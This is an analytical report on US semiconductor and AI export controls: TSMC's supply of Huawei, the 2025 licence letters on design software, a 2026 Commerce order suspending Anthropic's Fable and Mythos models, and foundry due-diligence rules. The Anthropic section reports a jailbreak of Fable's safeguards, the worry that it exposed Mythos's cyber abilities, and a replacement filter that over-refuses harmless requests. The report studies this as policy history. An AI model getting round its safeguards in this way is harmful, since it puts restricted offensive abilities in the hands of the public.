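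TSMC has more or less admitted this. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), an analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced production line in the next five or ten years without any American equipment, technology or intellectual property. C.C. Wei answered that a new generation of technology arrives every two years, that TSMC uses the best equipment it can get to keep up, and that progress would otherwise be "extremely difficult". He said TSMC was not working on such a line.

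### The year in which TSMC kept supplying Huawei

The analyst was asking because of Huawei. BIS had put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, citing an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US law and deceiving investigators about it. It added another 46 affiliates that August. American companies now needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and its new phones came without Google's apps.

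Within days of the listing, TSMC announced that it would keep shipping to Huawei, and it did. Its chips for Huawei contained too little controlled American content to reach the 25% minimum. The foreign direct product rule did not cover them either, because at that time it depended on the reason for control of the American technology, the reason for control of the finished product and the country of destination (Federal Register, 2020). An ordinary phone processor did not meet these criteria, even if many of the machines used to make it came from California.

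TSMC's sales to Huawei then appear to have risen sharply. TSMC does not name its main customers, but analysts told the Taipei Times (2021) that the second-largest was probably Huawei. TSMC disclosed that its second-largest customer accounted for less than 10% of revenue in 2018 and 14% in 2019, the year of the listing. That implies sales to Huawei grew by at least nearly half. If another company was second in 2018, Huawei bought even less that year and the increase was larger. Part of the increase was probably stockpiling. Huawei's inventories of all kinds were about 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, some 73% more than a year earlier.

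The listing therefore had nearly the opposite of its intended effect at TSMC, because Huawei learned from it that its supplies were in danger but could keep buying from its main source for another year. BIS would be unlikely to repeat this mistake with a relocating developer, because its advanced computing rule already covers accelerators everywhere. But a long public dispute before the listing could have the same effect if the developer used the time to buy accelerators.

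### The rules of May and August 2020

BIS closed most of the gap on 15 May 2020. The new rule created footnote 1 on the Entity List and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed foreign affiliates. If Huawei used specified chip-design software to develop a circuit, the design came under the EAR. If a foundry then used US-derived equipment to make a chip from a Huawei design, the chip also came under the EAR, whether or not the design did. The foundry needed a licence once it knew the chip was going to Huawei.

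This described TSMC's work for Huawei almost exactly. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, drew up the Kirin processors for its best phones and also the Ascend 910, an AI accelerator, and TSMC made both. Huawei was thus in the same position as an AI developer that designs its own accelerator and has no fab, and the closest precedent for stopping such a chip is the Ascend 910. (Huawei later got more accelerator dies out of TSMC through front companies.)

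The rule took effect the day BIS announced it, and a two-month public comment period followed. A savings clause let foundries ship chips already in production on 15 May to Huawei without a licence until 14 September. Those four months are roughly the time a wafer spends in the fab. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei almost at once. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported this by 18 May, according to TechCentral's *TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions* (2020). In July TSMC confirmed that it had accepted no orders from Huawei and started no wafers for it since 15 May, and that it planned no shipments to Huawei after 14 September.

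Huawei could still buy standard processors that another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, had designed and TSMC had made, because the May rule covered only chips built to Huawei's own designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control on 17 August to any item made with the specified US technology if Huawei was the buyer, consignee or end user, or if the item would go into something that Huawei produced or ordered. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* points out that it no longer mattered who had designed the chip.

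The August rule also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 places. Many were cloud-computing subsidiaries, and two, Huawei Cloud France and Huawei OpenLab Paris, were in France. BIS reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to get around the restrictions. So BIS has listed companies in allied countries before, including some that sell compute, but all of them belonged to a Chinese parent that was already on the list.

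BIS ended a temporary general licence that had allowed some dealings with Huawei since May 2019, mainly to keep existing networks and phones working. Thirteen companies and trade associations had asked BIS to continue it, warning that ending it would harm customers, particularly in rural America, and leave security holes in millions of phones that would no longer receive updates. BIS kept only a narrow permission for security work. A large AI developer would have many more American customers than Huawei had, so BIS would probably face stronger demands for similar exceptions.

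TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei on 15 September 2020, 16 months after the listing but only four months after BIS wrote a rule that covered them. It had stopped taking new orders within days of the rule.

### What the cut-off did to Huawei

The table sets TSMC's sales to its second-largest customer beside Huawei's own reported revenue and market researchers' estimates of its phone shipments.

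| Year | TSMC's sales to its second-largest customer, probably Huawei | TSMC's total revenue | Huawei's revenue | Huawei's phone shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Under 10% of revenue | NT$1,031 billion | 721 billion yuan | 206 million |
| 2019 | NT$152.9 billion (14%) | NT$1,070 billion | 859 billion yuan | 240 million |
| 2020 | NT$167.4 billion (12%) | NT$1,339 billion | 891 billion yuan | 189 million |
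| 2021 | Nothing from Huawei | NT$1,587 billion | 637 billion yuan | About 35 million |

Huawei used the grace period to stock up on chips. It bought more from TSMC in 2020 than in all of 2019, even though its purchases ended in mid-September, so it was buying about 55% faster. It briefly became the world's largest phone maker in the second quarter of 2020. Its revenue grew slightly that year because it was selling phones with chips that TSMC had already delivered.

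Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, and sales at its consumer division, which makes its phones, roughly halved. The phone figures overstate the direct effect of losing TSMC, because Huawei had sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020, and Honor had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year. But Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get components for it, so that loss was also largely a result of the cut-off. The lack of Google apps had also been hurting sales outside China since 2019, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of losing chips.

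The United States could have restricted Huawei more severely. In late 2020 it began to license some sales to the company again, including Qualcomm phone processors for older 4G networks. Huawei's sales to telecoms operators fell by only about 7% in 2021, probably because base stations sell in far smaller numbers than phones, so a stockpile of chips for them lasts longer. By 2024 Huawei's total revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, just above its 2019 level, helped by phone chips from SMIC.

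An AI developer is more like Huawei's network business than its phone business because it can keep using the accelerators it already has, and a year's warning would help it a lot. But Huawei also had large businesses that needed few advanced chips, a huge home market and a government determined to keep it in business. A developer that had just moved to Paris would have few of these advantages, and it would need new accelerators every year to keep up with its American competitors.

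### What TSMC gave up and what it stood to lose

The usual explanation for TSMC's obedience is that access to American tools is worth more than any customer. TSMC's 2020 revenue fits that explanation. NT$167.4 billion was about $5.7 billion at the exchange rate TSMC was using for its forecasts that summer. The rest of its revenue that year was about $40 billion, seven times as much, and nearly all of it depended on fabs with American equipment.

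Suppose TSMC had considered only one year's revenue, and defiance would have cost it either nothing or all its other sales. Giving up Huawei would then have been the better choice if TSMC saw more than one chance in seven that Washington would act. A fab can keep running for a while after its supply of spare parts stops, so the first-year loss would actually have been smaller and the necessary probability higher. Considering several years of revenue would have lowered it again, because TSMC would have fallen behind Samsung and Intel if Washington had acted.

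The fines mattered too. At twice the transaction's value, the fines for a year of illegal sales to Huawei on the scale of 2020 could have exceeded $11 billion, well over half of TSMC's profit that year. In its annual report, TSMC warns investors that breaking export-control and other laws could lead to, among other things, the denial of import or export permits and a suspension of production, but this is standard wording that also covers environmental rules. There is no public record of an American official telling TSMC that it would lose its tools, and TSMC never gave anyone a reason to say so.

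TSMC also had other buyers, which made losing Huawei much less costly. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that TSMC's net profit rose 81% year on year in the quarter before it confirmed the cut-off. On the call confirming the cut-off, TSMC predicted growth of more than 20% for the year, even after accounting for the US rules, and raised its capital budget to $16–17 billion. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that "some impact is inevitable" in the short term but that the company was making good progress in filling the gap.

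TSMC easily replaced the revenue it lost from Huawei. In 2021, the first full year without Huawei, its revenue rose by 18.5% to a record, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Sales to customers other than Huawei grew by about 35%. The largest customer, which analysts believe is Apple, increased its orders by NT$68.6 billion, enough to replace two-fifths of what Huawei had been buying. TSMC told investors that its results had not been materially affected.

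The threat and the demand from other buyers reinforced each other as reasons for TSMC to comply. If TSMC expected to resell half of Huawei's capacity, the risk to its tools that would justify complying falls from one in seven to one in fourteen. If it expected to resell all of it, almost any risk would be enough. But TSMC was lucky that the world ran short of chips in 2021, when foundries could sell nearly everything they made. Nobody has seen what TSMC would do if Washington told it to drop an eighth of its business during a slump.

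### Whether Taiwan's security explains it better

Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and hopes for its help if China attacks, so a Taiwanese company might do what Washington wants regardless of how much it needs American tools. The Global Taiwan Institute describes Taiwan as ceding some control over TSMC in the hope of a deeper American commitment to its defence. The timing offers some support for this view, since TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona on 15 May 2020, the same day as the rule against Huawei, and said the federal government had promised to support the project.

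But TSMC's behaviour in the year before is hard to reconcile with this. Washington had made its view of Huawei clear by May 2019, and Taiwan needed American protection just as much then. Yet TSMC kept supplying Huawei, sold it far more than before, and stopped only once a rule covered its chips. CnTechPost's *TSMC says no plans to continue supplying Huawei after Sept 14* (2020) repeats an earlier report that TSMC had asked Washington for permission to continue after the grace period. The source is weak, but such a request would have been normal for a company about to lose a customer of this size.

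Companies elsewhere also complied. Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling memory chips to Huawei in September 2020, but South Korea also relies on American protection, so their example doesn't show whether companies would comply without it. SMIC is better evidence because it is Chinese and has no such reliance. In August 2020 its management told investors that it would follow the rules after the September deadline and that other customers were ready to take the capacity. SMIC therefore had the same two reasons to comply as TSMC. BIS still put SMIC on the Entity List that December, and SMIC later made Huawei's most advanced phone chips. Pressure from Beijing may explain some of that change, but SMIC also had less access to American technology left to protect.

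Security probably made TSMC's decision easier, and it would have made defiance more awkward for Taiwan's government, but the tools and the law explain more of what happened. TSMC ignored a political preference for a year, then complied with a published rule that clearly covered its chips. A relocating developer could not expect TSMC to resist a formal order, but it might well keep receiving chips while American officials only complained.

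Much less money would be at stake than in 2020. The wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $260 million, less than a twentieth of what Huawei probably spent at TSMC in its last eight and a half months as a customer. Even ten such orders in one year would total less than half of that amount.

The developer's new government could still try to make compliance expensive. China did so in January 2021, after the shipments had ended, with a law that lets Chinese companies sue multinationals for losses they cause by obeying foreign rules. TSMC warned its investors about possible claims. The European Union has had a blocking statute since 1996, but it covers only certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not the EAR. France and the EU would have to agree to change that law before a French developer could use it against TSMC, and new orders would probably have stopped long before then.

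## Licence letters to single companies in 2025 and 2026

China's law of January 2021 let companies sue over lost supplies but could not restore them. In 2025 Beijing took the stronger step of holding up exports of metals that American factories needed, and within weeks Washington dropped new restrictions on chip-design software. BIS had imposed those restrictions by sending licence letters to the companies that sell the software, without publishing a rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, a US AI developer, the same kind of letter about the company's own models.

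### Forty days of restrictions on design software

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply chip-design software if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere else. Synopsys reported receiving a letter on 29 May, and Siemens also received one. Until then most Chinese customers could buy this software without a licence, because BIS had strict controls only on software for the most advanced transistors. The letters covered all customers in China, including the Chinese offices of Western companies, whatever they were designing.

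Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, support and new orders, and it withdrew the financial forecast it had issued the week before. Design software is easier to cut off than machinery, because the supplier issues keys that expire and provides updates and technical help online. Chinese engineers could probably have kept using the programs they had installed until their keys expired, but those versions would have become outdated as foundries moved to new processes.

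The suppliers also stood to lose revenue. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in its 2024 financial year and 12% of Cadence's, and shares in both companies fell by about 10% on the day the news broke. Siemens does not publish a comparable figure. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua had put the three companies' combined share of China's market at more than 70%, so Chinese designers had few good alternatives.

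BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, 40 days after the first one, and the companies began restoring access at once. Some of the damage lasted longer. In September Synopsys blamed a weak quarter on the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new design projects in China, and on problems at a large foundry customer. Its shares fell by about a third in a day.

A relocating developer that wanted to design its own accelerator could be treated the same way. Letters to three companies would cut it off from nearly all the good chip-design software. The 2025 restrictions applied to Siemens despite its German ownership. The suppliers would also have less reason to lobby for the developer, because it would be a much smaller customer than China.

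### What China had to trade

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Shipments dropped sharply, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

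The two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva on 12 May, and American officials understood that China would also release the magnets. China issued licences slowly, and each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. Washington then sent the software letters and restricted exports of jet-engine technology and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Negotiators reached a new understanding in London in June. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said later that month that the United States would remove its countermeasures once China delivered the rare earths.

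Nobody claimed that the software had become less dangerous in those 40 days. The letters arguably worked as a bargaining tool, since the United States got magnets in return for lifting restrictions it had only just created. But China also learned that it could regain access to American technology by withholding something the United States needed, and it soon tried this on a larger scale.

On 9 October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, China announced rules that closely resembled American export controls. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, compared with the usual American minimum of 25%. China also claimed control over rare-earth products made abroad with its technology, much as the United States does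 with American technology under the foreign direct product rule. China would review licence applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for the equipment used to make those chips. TSMC and its toolmakers could therefore have needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software". He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and both sides agreed to suspend measures for a year. China suspended its October rules before the 0.1% threshold took effect, and the United States suspended the extension of the Entity List. China kept its April licensing system but promised to make licences easier to get.

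Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The American one has been extended to January 2027, and China's has probably continued too, since it was part of the same bargain. But the extension is short, and both governments could bring their rules back quickly if talks failed.

A relocating developer could benefit from this kind of bargaining only if its new government had something Washington badly wanted and was willing to use it. France controls nothing as hard to replace as China's rare earths, and it would be defending one newly arrived company rather than a whole chip industry. Washington might still lift a restriction in return for an unrelated trade concession, but the developer could not rely on that. The prospect of a deal also would not encourage suppliers to defy an order in the meantime, since the software companies stopped selling at once and resumed when BIS let them.

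### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

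Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

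The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and officials feared it would give the public access to Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. The company ran these tests itself, but they are more specific than anything in the government's public account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

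The government's better argument concerns Anthropic's conduct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Lawfare also criticises the company for dismissing the government's concerns. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. Nearly all of this comes from people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to tell who was unreasonable.

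Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a disagreement that better evidence would not resolve. Anthropic's defence assumes that the government should restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Officials may instead think that a dangerous ability is reason enough for restriction, because nobody can take it back once it has spread. The second standard is easier to apply, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

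The shutdown ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, but that Fable remained restricted. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

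By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing capacity for joint research. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. As with the software letters, the government had imposed a restriction and then lifted it in exchange for something it wanted.

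The White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed without a letter, but objected to the practice as a long-term arrangement (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It may have found the request hard to refuse after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic.

### Whether using a model is an export

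Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent licence letters to chip and equipment companies about customers in China, but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. Lawyers have objected to it on three grounds, the most basic being that Anthropic was not exporting anything.

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model runs on a server and only its answer travels to France. The model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy, stay on the server. Mayer Brown notes that BIS, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software, like rented compute, as outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that.

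For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the technology behind the answer. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

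Commerce has two possible replies. One is that a user can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares the argument to one about ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version.

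The other reply is that the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it identified no controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

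Commerce has a much stronger case for controlling the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest example of controlled technology, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can copy them has far more access than a customer. A letter limited to the weights would probably have been easier to defend, but it would not have affected ordinary users. It might also have kept some of the company's researchers from fixing the problem.

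The second objection is that the laws Lutnick cited do not fit an order of this breadth. He relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Reuters quoted an expert as saying that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

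Section 4817 gives the government some support, because it mentions a notice to a single person as one form of interim control. But the section applies to technologies that several departments have identified through a process that includes public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

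Section 744.22 raises a different problem because it applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce could argue that nobody can know who is behind an account in Paris or Toronto, so only a worldwide requirement can keep out Chinese intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

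The third objection rests on free speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from restricting such materials under the emergency law behind most US sanctions. Lutnick used a different statute, which has no such limit, so this argument looks weak. The EAR does exclude published software, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly invoke that exclusion. But Anthropic let the public use Fable without publishing the model, which makes the exclusion harder to invoke.

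A direct First Amendment argument may be more promising, since the order stopped people in the United States from asking questions and reading the answers. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the courts finally decided whether it could require a licence. Hoefer therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. Courts have not yet settled how far the protection for source code extends to an AI model's answers.

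On the whole, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users. They may never get a ruling, because Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued and a court could decide that there is no order left to block. Whether or not the order was lawful, Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days.

### From a model to a shipment of chips

The Anthropic case shows that the government would use a licence letter even against a leading US developer that is large and important to American customers. Commerce acted the same day officials contacted the company about the jailbreak, according to the person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters. The company obeyed at once, although it thought the order was wrong.

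Lutnick restricted what Anthropic could supply but did not limit what it could buy. The company kept its accelerators and went on selling its other models. A letter about its chips would have gone to Nvidia or TSMC, so the case does not settle whether BIS can send suppliers such a letter about a company that is still incorporated in the United States.

A letter about chips would be easier to defend in one respect, because accelerators are physical goods already subject to the EAR. BIS would still need a reason to restrict a particular buyer. If it can require a licence for every foreigner because Chinese or Russian intelligence might misuse a model, it might apply similar reasoning to accelerators in a Paris data centre, though no court has approved such a broad reading.

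A chip ban would also have to last for months to have much effect, through lobbying and perhaps negotiations with the host government, whereas the software and Anthropic letters were no longer in force within six weeks. Anthropic's customers lost the two models immediately, but an 18-day gap in deliveries would hardly affect a developer with accelerators already running.

Anthropic had unusual help in getting its letter withdrawn. The shutdown hurt American companies that used Fable, and cybersecurity experts argued that it was making the country less safe. A developer that had moved to Paris would probably have fewer allies in Washington, though it might have more abroad. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the ban gave other governments a reason to build AI systems that Washington cannot switch off. A host government could therefore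 be more willing to defend the developer, but its support would not provide a supply of accelerators.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Prospect notes that the label usually goes to Chinese telecoms companies such as Huawei and that Anthropic was the first American company to receive it.

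The label concerns government purchasing and, despite its name, has nothing to do with Anthropic's supply of chips. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and require contractors to stop using them in their work for the government. Nvidia and TSMC can still do business with Anthropic, and Anthropic can sell to private customers.

The government applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. She issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

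Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on government procurement. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about software whose maker was able to build its contractual restrictions into the model, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

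That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Even a win for Anthropic would remove only the purchasing restrictions, and Commerce could still send the company another licence letter.

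## The rules on who may have chips made, buy them or rent them

A licence letter can stop a foundry from supplying a customer only if the foundry knows which orders are that customer's. TSMC had not knowingly shipped anything to Huawei since September 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC-made die. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. BIS has since written rules that make foundries, chip sellers and data centres check who their customers are, and especially where they are headquartered. Such rules would apply differently to a US developer from the day it moved, even if the US government had not yet decided to act against it.

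### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

A foundry does not normally see the finished accelerator or the data centre. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. TSMC told the Commerce Department about the match and stopped supplying Sophgo. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

In November 2024 TSMC told its Chinese customers that within days it would stop shipping them AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer. Commerce had sent TSMC a licence letter, according to Reuters, so BIS has already used a letter to make TSMC drop customers. But the letter concerned a whole class of Chinese buyers, and BIS has not publicly cut off a Western company this way.

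There is no official count of the dies. CSIS's figure is more than 2 million, and Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told Reuters the number was nearly 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C accelerator uses two such dies, so the dies would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators, before losses in packaging.

Reuters also reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum is usually twice the value of the sales, so if $1 billion was the maximum, Sophgo's orders were worth about $500 million. TSMC said it was cooperating with the department. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since. The case is therefore little guide so far to how severely BIS would punish a foundry that had been deceived, and Seagate's $300 million penalty remains the better indication for a foundry that had not been deceived.

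A relocating developer could try to order chips through another company, as Huawei did. That company would have to pass as the designer of a leading-edge accelerator, and the developer would still need memory, packaging and servers from suppliers that run their own checks. The developer could instead buy accelerators from Huawei, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records a BIS warning that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" the EAR unless the supplier had the necessary licences. A developer might therefore break American rules by using Ascends in a London data centre, even if its move there was legal.

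### What a foundry must assume about a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Sophgo problem in January 2025, the same month it listed the company, with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS describes the rule as help for foundries and packaging companies that want to comply with the EAR. Under its main provision, a foundry that makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or newer must presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator in the controlled category, 3A090.a, until it has grounds to think otherwise. Before that, a foundry could more easily accept a designer's own description of the chip's performance.

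A foundry can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer. The foundry may then rely on what the designer says about performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It estimates the number by multiplying the area of the dies by the transistor density of its process. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
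- A packaging company on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

The estimate is crude, but the manufacturer can check the facts behind it without trusting anyone. The processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion transistors, which is well under the limit. Rubin has 336 billion, about eleven times the limit. Any accelerator that could compete with Rubin will also exceed the limit, so a developer with its own design needs to be approved or authorized.

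The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and the start-up Cerebras. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Other designers could be authorized if they met the headquarters condition (Taiwan, or the mostly allied country groups A:1 and A:5) and gave the foundry information about their customers to pass on to BIS. At first this status had no time limit. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, after 13 April 2026 a designer has it only if it has applied for full approval within the past 180 days. BIS could therefore let a company's status lapse by not acting on its application in that time.

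A developer might get around this by having an approved company design its chip. OpenAI already works with Broadcom, and if TSMC may treat Broadcom as the designer, the order would initially count as coming from an approved company. But Broadcom is based in California, and BIS could order it to stop working with the developer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week of January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the headquarters test to accelerator buyers worldwide. BIS had used that test since 2023 against companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The new rule required a licence for accelerators going to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some countries and companies.

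The top tier consisted of eighteen close allies, including the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in top-tier countries could receive unlimited quantities of chips in those countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the bottom tier as Macau and the embargoed countries, and the middle tier as all other countries, including Israel, Singapore and the UAE. Each middle-tier country had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which it could double through an agreement with the US government. Orders below about 1,700 GPUs a year per customer did not need a licence.

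Large cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a general authorization to build data centres elsewhere. The regulation, as reproduced by the trade website CustomsMobile, let such a company put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, counting everything its parents and subsidiaries owned. It could put no more than 7% of that computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there.

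The rule would have affected a departing American developer differently depending on where it went, though BIS probably did not have such departures in mind. A developer that moved to London would have stayed in the top tier and been freed from the duty to keep half its compute in the United States. If it had moved to Singapore, it would have dropped to the middle tier and competed for a share of a national quota.

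The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. Morrison Foerster says that decision came amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The older licence requirements for China and much of the Middle East stayed in force.

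The Diffusion Rule is therefore weak evidence of what the US government will do, but it is reasonable evidence that BIS thinks the law lets it ration accelerators to friendly countries and tell American companies where to put theirs. No court tested that view. The protests also suggest that restricting a whole allied country to catch one developer would meet far more resistance than an order naming the developer.

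### The November 2026 rule and chips of one's own design

The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is narrower and aimed mainly at China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could still get advanced computing power: renting it abroad, having chips diverted through a third country, and designing its own chips for a foreign foundry to make. The rule restricts all three, and in doing so sets conditions for designers, buyers and data centres with no connection to China.

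The designer's headquarters now matters more than it did in 2025. The earlier foundry rule governed how a chip was classified, and a controlled accelerator going to Britain or France still needed no licence. The November rule's licence requirement for designers that are neither approved nor authorized has no exception for friendly destinations, so it would cover even a British developer's accelerators going to a British data centre.

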